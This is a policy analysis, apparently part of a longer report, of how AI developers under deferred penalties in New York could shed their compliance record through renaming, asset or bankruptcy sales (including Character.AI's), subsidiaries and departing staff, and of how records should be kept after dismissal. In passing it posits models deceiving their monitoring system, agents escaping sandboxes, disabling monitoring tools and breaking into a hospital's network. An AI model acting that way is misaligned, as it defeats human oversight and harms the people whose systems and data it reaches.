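If the man with the $90 jacket changed his name during his six-month term, the police could still identify him by his fingerprints, but a company has no comparable permanent identifier. Its owners can rename it, merge it, sell its models or let it go bankrupt, and the engineers who caused a breach may all work somewhere else a month later.

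The developer in the March 2027 example is under a deferral from June 2027 to June 2028. If its business changes hands during that time, New York's attorney general needs to know who must keep the company's promises, who pays if a court revives the penalty, and whose next violation falls under the $3 million cap for repeat violations. Courts have long-standing rules about who pays, but those rules don't determine whose next violation counts as a repeat.

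| What the company does | Who normally owes the old penalty | The regulator's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its name | The same company | Officials may not connect the two names |
| Merges into another company | The surviving company | Few, if someone tells the regulator |
| Sells its models and other assets | The seller | The seller may have no business left to supervise |
| Sells its assets in bankruptcy | The bankrupt seller, which may never pay | A court order may protect the buyer |
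| Has a subsidiary take the blame | The subsidiary | The rest of the group keeps a clean record |
| Licenses its models and loses its staff to another company | The original company | The people involved now work elsewhere |

### What a buyer inherits

A company that changes its name or gets new shareholders still owes whatever it owed before. In a merger under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the surviving company takes on all the debts and duties of the one that disappears.

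Buying a company's assets is different. A buyer that pays for the models, chips, brand and customer contracts normally takes on none of the seller's liabilities. Lawyers call the exceptions successor liability. In *Schumacher v. Richards Shear Co.* (1983), the New York Court of Appeals listed four situations in which the buyer is liable:

- it agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication;
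- the deal was really a merger, which lawyers call a *de facto* merger;
- the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller;
- the parties made the deal fraudulently, to escape the liabilities.

New York courts identify a *de facto* merger by asking whether the seller's owners now own part of the buyer, whether the seller closed soon after the deal, and whether the managers, staff and premises stayed the same. Mere continuation is harder to prove. In *Schumacher*, a worker hurt by a shearing machine sued the company that had bought the manufacturer's business. The court held that the buyer wasn't a continuation of the manufacturer, because the manufacturer still existed as a "distinct, albeit meager, entity". But it let him argue that the buyer itself should have warned of the machine's dangers.

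A developer could therefore sell its models to a competitor for cash and keep a small office open, and the deferral would not carry over to the competitor. Escaping the deferral would be harder if the developer's own investors moved the models into a new company that they also owned, because that looks much more like a *de facto* merger.

A buyer that inherits the old penalty still may not inherit the record. Successor liability determines who pays the penalty for the late report of March 2027. But if the buyer files its own report late in 2029, the RAISE Act doesn't specify whether that is the buyer's first violation or a subsequent one. A court that reads penalty laws narrowly would probably call it the first.

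Federal prosecutors deal with part of this problem by contract. The Justice Department's standard deferred prosecution agreement requires a company that sells or merges the relevant business while the agreement is in force to write its obligations under the agreement into the sale contract. The buyer must also accept that prosecutors can decide whether it has broken the agreement. The company must usually tell prosecutors about the deal at least 30 days in advance.

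An AI deferral should have a similar clause and say whether the seller's violation will count against the buyer. The advance notice may be the most useful part. If the seller left the clause out of the sale contract, the seller would be breaking its deferral, but the buyer would have made no promise to the state. An attorney general who knew about the sale beforehand could object while the seller still had something to lose.

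### How a bankruptcy sale can cut off old claims

Under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can sell its property free of "any interest in such property" if certain conditions are met. Buyers pay more for assets that come without old claims, and the extra money goes to the company's creditors, who may include people it has harmed.

Courts have read the phrase broadly. American Airlines bought most of the bankrupt airline TWA's assets in 2001. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that American had acquired those assets free of employees' discrimination claims, including some that a federal agency was pursuing.

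A bankruptcy court may not be able to remove a record of past violations, because the record is not a debt or a claim. The closest precedents concern unemployment insurance. States charge higher contributions to employers that have laid off many people, and often apply the old employer's rate to whoever buys the business. In *Wolverine Radio* (1991), a federal appeals court let Michigan do this after a bankruptcy sale. In 2013, an appellate panel in New England reached the opposite result for OPK Biotech, treating the old rate as an interest that the sale had wiped out. A prior violation under the RAISE Act would work much like a history of layoffs, because it would raise the penalty for the buyer's next violation. If an attorney general relied on *Wolverine Radio* to count the earlier violation against the buyer, the buyer would cite the OPK Biotech decision in response.

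A company that hides a problem may leave its buyer less protected. General Motors sold its business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy, under an order that cut off most old claims. The old company knew, or should have known, that some of its cars had faulty ignition switches, but it didn't warn the owners that the sale could affect their claims. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the order couldn't bar many of those claims because the owners had never had a proper chance to object. A state could make the same argument if a developer concealed an incident until after its bankruptcy sale, so a careful buyer would want to see the incident log.

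### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its sale is a current example of what regulators face when an AI company sells its models while still under investigation. However, the company is far too small to be a large frontier developer, and the states' complaints about it concern children's safety and privacy.

The company set out to sell its assets free and clear of claims "to the fullest extent authorized by section 363", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Within two days of the filing, dozens of attorneys general had told the court that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for a buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data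 conditions*, found none of them in the template contract that the company filed in November. Under the template, investigations by attorneys general also would not count as a serious problem with the deal.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was the opening bidder for the app and the models. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it was incorporated in Delaware on November 13 and that Character.AI named it as a bidder the next day. The company tried to keep its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid.

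The signed contract for Character.AI's sale requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The order also can't impose duties that the buyer hasn't accepted. Character.AI's promises in the contract about minors and its dealings with attorneys general expire at closing.

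The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Smirks and Pangs won the auction anyway, with a bid worth over $32 million. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to close it around the end of the month.

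If the judge approves the order that the contract calls for, a company less than two months old will own the models without liability for what happened to users before the sale. The states could still act against anything the new owner does wrong, but they had only 13 days to object to the sale after the company published its notice. An attorney general with a deferral in force would need to react just as fast, in a court that may be in another state, so the deferral agreement should require the developer to notify the attorney general before it files for bankruptcy.

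### Chameleon carriers

Trucking and bus companies can escape a bad safety record much more easily, by applying for a new registration number under a new name and continuing to use the same vehicles. The federal trucking regulator, FMCSA, keeps each company's safety history under its registration number. Officials call companies that do this chameleon or reincarnated carriers.

In August 2008, a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. Its operator, Iguala BusMex, was the new identity of a company that FMCSA had ordered off the road less than two months earlier. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified 20 bus companies that had probably reopened under new identities, about 9% of those that FMCSA had shut down in two years.

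The GAO later extended the search to the whole industry. It counted a new applicant as having chameleon attributes if its registration details matched those of an older carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a history of violations. The GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) found 759 such applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new carriers.

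These applicants were only suspected of being chameleons. A woman who took over her father's trucks after he had collected a string of violations could match on both counts. Still, a crash rate three times as high is good evidence that the old record was worth knowing, because it predicted danger after the name changed.

FMCSA was missing most of them. In 2010 it vetted only new bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of applicants. It extended the checks to freight carriers in 2016. A 2010 decision by one of its own officials had also left unclear whether investigators had to meet a state or a federal test to prove that two carriers were really one. They gathered evidence for both, which took longer, and the results could differ from state to state.

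#### Joining the old record to the new one

FMCSA's *Amendment to Agency Rules of Practice* (2012) created a procedure for these cases, now section 386.73 of Title 49 of the federal regulations. Officials can order the new carrier to stop operating, merge its record with the old carrier's "for all purposes", or both.

They must find that someone used a new identity or an affiliated company to avoid an order, a legal requirement, a penalty, an enforcement action or a link to a bad safety history. They must also find "substantial continuity" between the old and new carriers, or common ownership or control. The rule lists 13 factors, including:

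- who owns and manages each company;
- whether they share vehicles, drivers, premises, insurance or customers;
- what the new company paid for the old one's assets;
- when the old company closed and the new one opened.

A companion rule also lets officials link carriers that have a "common familial relationship", according to the text published by J. J. Keller, a compliance firm.

FMCSA's *Operations out of service and record consolidation proceedings (reincarnated carriers)* (2024) requires the agency to state its facts and legal grounds in the order, which takes effect on the 21st day. The carrier has 15 days to ask for a review, and a request normally puts the order on hold. A carrier that doesn't ask in time is treated as admitting the facts. If it later fixes the underlying problems, it can apply to have the order lifted.

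This procedure would suit AI better than the *Schumacher* test. It doesn't require the old company to close, so a seller couldn't protect the buyer by keeping an office open. New York could replace the vehicles and drivers on the list with model weights, training code, computing contracts and safety staff. However, the procedure requires an evasive purpose, so it wouldn't cover an honest sale to a competitor, and officials would need some other reason to apply the record to that buyer.

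Companies that return under a new name should be much easier to find in AI than in trucking. Roughly twice as many trucking companies enter the industry each year as regulators can audit, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and reporters would notice if one of them came back under another name. An AI regulator mainly needs the legal power to link the new company's record to the old one's.

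#### Britain's rule on reusing a name

Britain has a rule against almost the opposite practice, in which the directors of a failed company start another with a similar name, keeping the old customers and leaving the debts behind. Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 applies to anyone who was a director in the 12 months before a company went into insolvent liquidation. For five years, that person can't help run another business under the same name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection, without a court's permission or a recognised exception. Someone who breaks the rule commits a crime and can be personally liable for the new company's debts.

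The rule would not stop a chameleon company, which wants to drop its old name, and it doesn't apply to a solvent developer that reorganises. But it is a useful precedent for restricting the people who ran a company, since they are harder to replace than the company.

#### What a new identity would have to cost

The earlier enforcement model, in which inspectors watch past violators more closely, fails if a new identity is cheap. In that example, being watched costs a company about $3.1 million more than being in good standing. A watched company that can get a new identity for less than that will buy one and keep breaking the rule. If a new identity costs $1 million and inspectors catch the company about once every ten years, escaping its record costs $100,000 a year on average, compared with $2 million a year for complying. A well-known developer would lose far more than $3.1 million by giving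 up its name. But it might spend less than $3.1 million on lawyers to move its models to a sister company and license the name back, so a record should cover affiliates.

### Subsidiaries and departing staff

A large group can also keep its record clean by choosing which of its companies pleads guilty. In 2009, the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the illegal marketing of several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra, but a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty instead of Pfizer itself. A conviction for health care fraud can exclude a company from government health programmes, which would have been disastrous for Pfizer and for patients who depended on its drugs.

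CNN reported in 2010 that the Pfizer subsidiary had never sold a pill. It was incorporated on the day in March 2007 when Pfizer's lawyers and federal prosecutors agreed that it would plead guilty in an earlier case. The government excluded the subsidiary from its health programmes, but Pfizer kept selling to them. The same subsidiary pleaded guilty again in the Bextra case.

A deferral for an AI developer should therefore name the parent company as well as the subsidiary that trained the model or filed the late report. Otherwise, the next late report could come from a different subsidiary with a clean record. The attorney general could argue that the RAISE Act allows a court to treat the whole group as one developer, because a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", according to the insurance publisher IRMI's summary of the definitions. But the Act mentions affiliates only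 when it measures a developer's revenue, and a company could argue that the legislature would have mentioned them again if it had wanted their violations to count together.

#### Cruise after its agreement

When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it planned to combine the two companies' technical teams, Fortune (2024) reported. By February 2025 GM had taken full control and cut about half of Cruise's staff, nearly 1,000 people, according to Claims Journal's *GM Takes Full Control of Cruise in Autonomous Personal Vehicle Shift* (2025). The remaining staff were to work on driver assistance for GM's own cars.

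Cruise LLC still exists as a legal entity and, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*, is still fighting a lawsuit by investors in its own name. Its agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, requires it to run a safety compliance programme until late 2027, but the programme is of little use now that Cruise has no robotaxis. The work that could produce another false crash report now takes place at GM. Whether a false report by GM would breach the agreement depends on how the agreement treats the parent company and any transfer of the business.

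Nothing suggests that GM absorbed Cruise to escape the agreement. The fine was $500,000, while GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise and expected to save $1 billion a year by restructuring it. Ordinary business decisions can defeat the purpose of a deferral even when no one is trying to evade it. The conditions should therefore apply to the activity, such as testing models for cyberattacks, whichever company in the group carries it out.

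#### When the staff leave and the company stays

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left before the company went bankrupt. In 2024 Google hired them and some of the company's researchers, and paid $2.7 billion to license its technology, a figure given in AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Google didn't buy the company, so Character.AI kept its users and its legal problems.

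Successor liability doesn't fit a deal like Google's with Character.AI. The seller continues to operate, its owners don't become owners of the buyer, and it keeps its models and only licenses them. If Character.AI had been under a deferral, it would have kept every obligation but lost many of the people who knew how to meet them, and Google would have started with a clean record.

Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) names both founders as defendants alongside the company, even though they had left it. A state can sue people who have moved to a new employer, but only if it has a claim against them as individuals. New York's million-dollar penalties apply to large frontier developers, so an engineer who delayed an incident report would not face one.

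### What New York's disclosure rule catches

New York already has the beginnings of a system for tracking developers. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give every name the company does business under. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who owned that much of it or its predecessors in the past five years.

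The developer has to renew the statement every two years, and sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state's new AI office can impose a $1,000 daily penalty for a missing statement or for uncorrected false information.

This would make it difficult for a developer to conceal its identity simply by changing its name or forming a new company. If the developer in the March 2027 example took a new name in 2028, it would have to tell the office. If its investors moved the models to a new private company, the list of past and present owners would show the overlap. The office also publishes a list of the developers that have filed, though not their contact details.

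Other changes would be easier to miss:

- **Public companies.** A listed company has to name only those who own at least 50% of it. Most listed companies would name nobody.
- **Licences.** A licence doesn't transfer ownership of a model, so a deal like Google's might not require a new statement unless the office considered it a material change.
- **Staff.** The statement includes contact people but not the executives responsible for safety.
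- **Violations.** The company doesn't have to list its earlier violations or deferrals, or those of the company that sold it a model.

A new buyer may also fall outside the section, because the $500 million revenue test uses the previous calendar year. Suppose the developer sells its best model in March 2028 to an independent company formed that February. The buyer had no revenue in 2027, so it can't become a large frontier developer until January 2029, even if the model earns it $2 billion in the meantime. If a large investment firm controls the buyer, the firm's revenue also counts toward the test.

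The definition of a frontier developer also leaves a gap, because it covers only those who have trained a frontier model or started to. A company that bought a finished model and only sold access to it might not qualify. It could qualify if it fine-tuned the model, because the computing total includes the original training run as well as later modifications. But the company would probably argue that it hadn't done the original training.

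The office could fill some of these gaps without new legislation, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could ask each developer whether it or any predecessor has had a deferral, which earlier models its current ones came from, and who is responsible for reporting incidents. The definitions would be harder to fix, but the legislature could provide that anyone who buys a frontier model from a large developer takes on the seller's duties for that model from the day of the sale.

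The daily penalty is also small. A company that hid a former owner for a year would owe $365,000 under the section, far less than the $2 million that a prior violation can add to New York's cap. The attorney general might be able to seek more if the same lie broke another part of the Act.

### Who or what should carry the record

A regulator could attach the record to any of four things.

| The record attaches to | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who might suffer unfairly |
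|---|---|---|---|
| The company | New names and mergers | Asset sales and sister companies | Staff and shareholders who arrived later |
| Its controllers | New companies with the same owners | Sales to strangers | Investors with no say in safety |
| The model and its derivatives | Sales and licences of the model | The same people building a new model | Buyers who had no part in the breach |
| Responsible officers | Staff who move to a competitor | Failures with no single cause | Engineers who take the blame for their bosses |

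The best choice depends on what went wrong. A report is usually late because of the developer's people and procedures. If the developer sold the model to a competitor with a good reporting system, treating the competitor as a repeat offender would be pointless. But the March 2027 model had also been deceiving its monitoring system, and it might do the same under a new owner, so the buyer would need the technical file on the incident whether or not it inherited the violation.

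Regulators have attached remedies to models. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to destroy models built with biometric information, and in 2022 it obtained a similar order covering children's data against WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, notes that the states cited such cases when they asked the bankruptcy court to exclude some of Character.AI's models from the sale. Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it keeps records of the sources of each model's training data. If a small company can do that, a large frontier developer can probably trace which of its models descend from one that misbehaved.

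It is hard to decide which later models the record should cover, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. After a few years, a single flawed model could have dozens of distant descendants, some at other companies. A regulator could reasonably limit the record to models that started from the same weights, and extend it to others only if tests found the same behaviour.

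The 5% threshold in section 1428 is useful for identifying connections but too low for assigning blame. A pension fund that owns 6% of a developer doesn't decide when the developer reports an incident. The record should follow only those who controlled the company when the breach happened, which would include a parent like Pfizer but exclude most investors.

Regulators should take the most care when attaching a record to individual officers. The person who signs an incident report is the easiest to identify and may be the one who argued for filing it sooner. If signing a report meant the record would follow them to their next job, experienced safety staff would have good reason to refuse the role. A regulator should name an individual only after giving them a hearing and finding that they personally caused or concealed the breach.

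An inherited record would also lower the price of a company's assets, though not by much under the current state laws. A buyer that thinks it has a 50% chance of being penalised for a violation of its own might offer $1 million less, the average cost of a prior violation in the earlier example. That would be about 3% of the winning bid for Character.AI, and the creditors would bear the loss. The reduction would be negligible for a developer worth billions.

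The Justice Department already protects honest buyers. Under a policy Lisa Monaco announced in 2023, a company that discovers crimes at a business it has just bought can usually avoid prosecution if it reports them within six months of closing and fixes the problem within a year. Prosecutors also don't count those crimes against the buyer in later cases. An AI regulator could make the same offer to anyone who bought a developer while its penalty was deferred, as long as the seller's owners didn't control the buyer.

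## Which records should survive dismissal, for whom and for how long

Suppose New York defers the penalty for the late report of March 2027, and a court dismisses the case in June 2028. The Department of Financial Services still has the incident report, the attorney general has the agreement and the auditor's findings, and the company has the logs. Someone has to decide who may read each record, what they may do with it and when to destroy it. American states have had to make the same decisions about the records of people whose criminal cases ended without a conviction, and they have reached different answers.

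### Whether the police may use a sealed case

The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Survey of law enforcement access to sealed non-conviction records* found that half the states restricted police use of these records in ordinary work. Twelve states barred it, eleven required a court order and two required a formal written request. The other 25 let police use the records or, in Wisconsin's case, didn't seal them at all.

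South Carolina requires police and prosecutors to destroy the record of a dismissed charge, but they can keep it for three years and 120 days first, or longer if an investigation is still open. New York keeps the record but requires the police to get a court order before they use it. In California, the police can use the record of a sealed arrest as freely as an unsealed one.

Two of the twelve states that barred police access have since changed their laws. Vermont now seals most of these records instead of expunging them. *An act relating to sealing criminal history records* (Vermont General Assembly, 2025) lets police and prosecutors use a sealed record for any criminal justice purpose, but they usually need a court order to show it to anyone else. Anyone who knowingly opens or discloses a sealed record without authority faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000. If no other state had changed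 its law, Vermont's change would give police access a majority, 26 states to 24.

On July 1, 2026, Virginia courts began automatically sealing misdemeanour charges that end in an acquittal or a final dismissal, unless the defendant objects (Code of Virginia, *Sealing of Criminal History Record Information and Court Records*). Judges can still consider a sealed charge when they set bail or a sentence. Defendants can still petition for expungement, which goes further than sealing.

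Virginia controls access by listing the permitted uses of a sealed record. The Code of Virginia's *Disposition of records when an offense is sealed* lists 28, from checking firearm buyers to screening jurors. But another clause lets government agencies share sealed records to carry out any duty under state or federal law, so the list restricts officials much less than it seems to. An AI law that took this approach would need a short list and no such clause.

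A stricter rule is not much use if officials ignore it. In a class action that began in 2018, New Yorkers alleged that the city's police routinely used sealed arrest records to investigate people. A judge ordered the police to stop in September 2021. The next year, the police disclosed sealed information about ten people at a press conference, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *R.C. v. City of New York*. The judge found that the police had broken his order but imposed no sanctions, because the officials might have acted in good faith.

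He then ordered the police to adopt a detailed plan, with a list of authorised staff, audits twice a year and logs of who had opened the records. Kern (2024), writing for an appeals court in *R.C. v. City of New York*, threw out the plan because the judge had imposed it before deciding the case, but left the 2021 order in force. An AI regulator could still use access logs. If officials had to record each time they opened the file on a dismissed case, and why, the company would have some way to find out whether anyone had misused it.

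### Files kept only to check for an earlier deferral

Some laws that clear a first offence preserve a limited record of it, so that nobody can receive first-offender treatment twice. The clearest example is the U.S. Code's *Special probation and expungement procedures for drug possessors*, which lets a judge put a first offender on probation for up to a year without entering a conviction, then dismiss the case if he keeps the conditions. The Justice Department then keeps a nonpublic record, which courts can use only to check whether he qualifies for the same leniency, or for a related expungement, in a later case.

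A defendant who was under 21 at the time of the offence can also have every official record of the case expunged except the Justice Department's nonpublic one, and can then deny the arrest without committing perjury.

New York has a similar rule for the special ACD it offers in some cannabis cases, set out in the New York State Senate's *Adjournment in contemplation of dismissal in cases involving marihuana*. Someone who has had one of these ACDs can't normally get another. After dismissal, the court seals the records of a defendant with no previous criminal conviction and, as after an ordinary ACD, the law treats the arrest and prosecution as if they had never happened. But a later court can order the file opened for one purpose, to check whether the defendant qualifies for a second cannabis ACD.

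The New York rule also lets a judge grant a second cannabis ACD in exceptional circumstances, such as when a guilty plea would probably lead to deportation.

Mississippi's version is looser. Its expungement law, which FindLaw reproduces, has a state agency keep a nonpublic record "solely" to determine whether someone is a first offender, but the next sentence lets district attorneys keep their own nonpublic records for law enforcement. A separate provision, FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 45. Public Safety and Good Order § 45-27-21*, creates a confidential database that prosecutors and the board that certifies police officers can consult by written request. They can use an expunged conviction to enforce the limit of one first-offender disposition, to identify habitual offenders, and to decide who can be a police officer. An AI law should put all the permitted uses in one section, so that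 no other provision undoes a promise of limited use.

A limited-use record would suit AI developers because it only has to show that the company has had a deferral, which avoids any argument about guilt. Vermont's confidential index of sealed cases contains only the person's name and date of birth, the docket number and the offence. A developer's record could similarly list the names of the company and its affiliates, the docket number, the duty at issue, and the dates of the incident and the dismissal. An attorney general in another state could then ask whether the company had used up its deferral without seeing anything else.

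The federal drug rule allows a person this leniency only once in a lifetime. That seems too strict for a company that may operate for decades under several sets of managers. The American schemes for pilots, polluters and taxpayers block further leniency for three to five years, and five years from dismissal would be reasonable for AI developers. A company could wait out the five years and then break the rules again, but the attorney general wouldn't have to offer it another deferral.

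### Which reasons for secrecy apply to a company

A person's record is usually sealed to protect their privacy and help them find work and housing. These reasons hardly apply to a frontier developer, but its employees do have a claim to privacy, so published records should normally omit their names.

Protection from unproven accusations applies to companies more directly. Kern traces New York's sealing law to a principle in the governor's 1976 memo approving it, that nobody should suffer merely because of an accusation no court sustained. A developer that accepted a deferral to avoid a lawsuit could reasonably claim the same protection.

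Companies also have reasons for secrecy that the man with the $90 jacket doesn't. A detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help a competitor copy the test or an attacker repeat the escape. New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the exemption still applies after the state's AI office sends a report to another government agency.

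Lawsuits are another worry. Suppose a developer's agents broke into a hospital's network, copied some files and did no other damage. A signed account of the incident would be useful to the hospital, to patients whose data was in the files and to shareholders who thought the company had misled them. If every admission to the attorney general could become evidence in private lawsuits, the company's lawyers would advise it to admit as little as possible. That is a good reason to limit how litigants can use the admissions, but it doesn't justify hiding the incident from the hospital.

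### The facts of the incident

California and New York will tell the public very little about individual incidents. Each state's AI reporting office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

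Such reports can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital can't use them to find out whether its own supplier had one. There are so few large frontier developers that the reports may not keep them anonymous either. If California reported that one developer had lost control of a model in July, journalists could probably work out which, but nobody could learn much from a report that gave only the number of incidents that year. New York's office can publish somewhat more useful reports, because it may add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

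A deferral agreement could require a more useful document, a two- or three-page public summary that names the company and explains what the model did, what harm it caused and what the company has changed. The attorney general should publish it once the company has fixed the weakness. It should stay public permanently because other developers can learn from old failures as well as recent ones.

The main danger is that a mistaken summary cannot be withdrawn once people have read it. The judge in the New York police case said that "once a sealed document is seen it cannot be unseen", as quoted in The Bronx Defenders' *Court Orders NYPD to Stop Accessing Sealed Arrest Records*. If the attorney general wrongly blamed a company for an intrusion, its customers might leave long before any correction appeared. The summary should therefore contain only facts that the company has accepted or an independent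 auditor has confirmed, and the company should be able to add a reply. Federal contractors already have a similar right under a rule in the Federal Register (2010), which lets them comment on information the government posts about their integrity in a federal database and keeps the comments there as long as the entry remains.

Regulators need the full report as well as the summary. New York's office can send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's list of recipients is narrower in the text of SB 53 on AGORA. It covers the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include another state's regulator. California could therefore find it harder than New York to warn the other state about a dangerous model.

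Sharing the file could let Illinois use New York's evidence to seek its own penalty. A developer has little reason to object to this when the violation is a late report, because it also has to report the incident to Illinois, where officials can see the date for themselves. It has more reason to object when the file contains admissions that Illinois doesn't have. In that case, it could ask the attorneys general of both states to sign the same deferral before it admits anything.

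### The allegation

After a clean term, no court will have decided whether the March 2027 report broke the law. Deleting the allegation would be fairest to a company with a good defence, but often futile. If the attorney general had filed a lawsuit, reporters would have copies of the complaint. An official who told them that no record existed, as Kentucky requires for an expunged criminal case, would look dishonest or foolish.

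The state can more easily control what its own officials do with the allegation. The attorney general should keep the full notice for five years after dismissal and then delete it. The limited-use record would show that the company had already received a deferral, and the notice would show whether a new case resembled the old one. Neither should count as proof of a violation. To seek the higher cap for a repeat violation, the attorney general would have to prove the 2027 failure from the evidence, and the new violation would have to fall within the same five years.

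Federal contracting rules also distinguish accusations from acknowledged fault. Companies bidding for large federal contracts must disclose certain convictions and findings of fault from the last five years. They must also disclose a settlement if they acknowledged fault and the case could have led to one of those outcomes. The government's database contains only brief descriptions covering the most recent five years, according to the U.S. Code (2019).

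However, the disclosure rule covers only proceedings connected with a federal contract or grant, according to the procurement website SamSearch. A deferral over a late report to New York would usually fall outside it, even if the developer had admitted everything. Federal agencies buying AI would need to read the public summary or ask the developer. They should be free to consider the facts of the incident, but not to reject a bid just because of a past allegation.

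Limiting access to the allegation could also hide favouritism. If voters couldn't tell what the attorney general had accused a company of, they couldn't judge whether the deal was too lenient. The public order dismissing the case should therefore name the duty at issue and state that no court decided whether the company broke it.

### The agreed statement of facts

An agreed statement is more reliable than an allegation because the company has signed it. The attorney general might still need the statement after dismissal, either to reopen the case or to prove the first failure if there is another, so the office should keep both the statement and the notice for five years.

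Once the case is closed, officials should need a specific reason to open the statement. In Nevada, for example, a court can let prosecutors inspect the sealed record of a person's dismissed charge if new evidence has led to their arrest for the same or a similar offence, and the evidence is strong enough that they will probably stand trial. For a developer, the reason could be credible evidence of a similar violation or of a false claim in the statement.

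The legislature could also bar private litigants from using the statement to prove that the company was at fault. The attorney general can't promise this alone, because an agreement between the state and a company doesn't bind the judge in someone else's lawsuit. The rule would cover only the signed statement, so the hospital could still ask a court for the company's logs and question its engineers under oath.

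That would be hard on the hospital, which would have to pay lawyers to prove what the company had already admitted to the state. If the breach had seriously harmed the hospital's patients, the company shouldn't have received a deferral. In less serious cases, a judge should be able to release the statement to a direct victim, but not to shareholders or competitors. Companies might respond by signing vaguer statements, so the attorney general should refuse a deferral to any company that won't include specific times and events.

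### The conditions and the compliance reports

The conditions should be public from the start of the term and stay public. Employees need to know them to report a breach, and other developers can learn what the state expects. The attorney general can withhold a detail that would reveal a weakness, such as the name of a monitoring tool that agents have learned to disable, until the company has fixed the weakness.

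The company's reports during the term need more protection. They would include near misses, which the company might not have to disclose without the deferral. If the attorney general could use near misses to seek penalties years later, the company would have a reason to describe them vaguely or not look for them. The attorney general, the AI office and the auditor should be able to use the reports to supervise the company, revive the original case and prove that the company lied. They should keep the reports for five years after dismissal, in case the closing statement turns out to be false.

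Other developers would also benefit from the reports. In the New York police case, the plaintiffs proposed "de-identified" copies of sealed records, without details that could identify the arrested person. Police could then have used them to investigate officers' misconduct. An AI regulator could similarly remove company names from near-miss reports, as NASA does with pilots' names. But one distinctive escape might be enough to identify the developer. The regulator could reduce that risk by combining near misses from several companies and waiting a year before publishing them.

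Even so, a company could have 20 near misses during its term without the public hearing about any of them. To avoid a gap like the one Bonta alleges in OpenAI's disclosures, the dismissal order should at least give the number of near misses by broad type, such as escapes from a test environment and interference with monitoring. Readers might think a high number means the company is dangerous when it reflects honest reporting, so the auditor should add a sentence on how thoroughly the company looked for near misses.

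### The dismissal order

The dismissal order should be public permanently, partly for the company's sake. A customer who finds a 2027 news story about a deceptive model should also be able to find out how the case ended. Virginia lets a defendant object to the automatic sealing of a misdemeanour charge, and a defendant who wanted proof that a court had dismissed the charge might well object.

The order will become less informative as the company changes. By 2038, the developer may have new managers and different models, and it would be unfair to judge it by a late report from 2027. The Justice Department faced the same problem with repeat corporate offenders. In September 2022, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors to give less weight to criminal cases that a company had resolved more than ten years before the new misconduct began, and to civil and regulatory cases resolved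 more than five years before.

"Less weight" leaves a lot to each prosecutor's judgment. A firm limit would be more predictable. After June 2033, five years after dismissal, officials couldn't use the order against the company, though anyone could still read it. But if the company repeated the same failure in July 2033, the state would have to treat it as new. To address this, a legislature could let the court extend the period when approving a deferral for an unusually dangerous incident.

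### Logs and model versions

The technical evidence is the part of the file most useful for safety and most dangerous to publish. It includes the agents' logs, the test settings and a saved copy of the model. With these, an investigator could rerun the model and check whether a newer model behaves the same way.

Developers could legally lose or delete this evidence. The incident-reporting sections of the California and New York laws don't require them to keep the logs behind a report. Both laws require a developer that publishes a redacted safety document to keep the full text for five years (for New York, see Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). But a developer that published a redacted framework in March 2027 could destroy the full version in March 2032, 15 months before officials had to stop using the dismissed case.

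The deferral agreement should therefore set its own retention period. The company should keep the technical evidence for five years after dismissal or for as long as anyone uses the model or another built from the same weights, whichever is longer. Any new owner of the model should receive a copy of the evidence, regardless of which company has the breach on its legal record.

The regulator could keep a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. It doesn't need to store the model itself, which would make its office a target for thieves. If the company changed a log, the log's hash would no longer match the regulator's copy, so the regulator would know that someone had altered the log. This works only if the regulator gets the hash before anyone has had much chance to edit the log.

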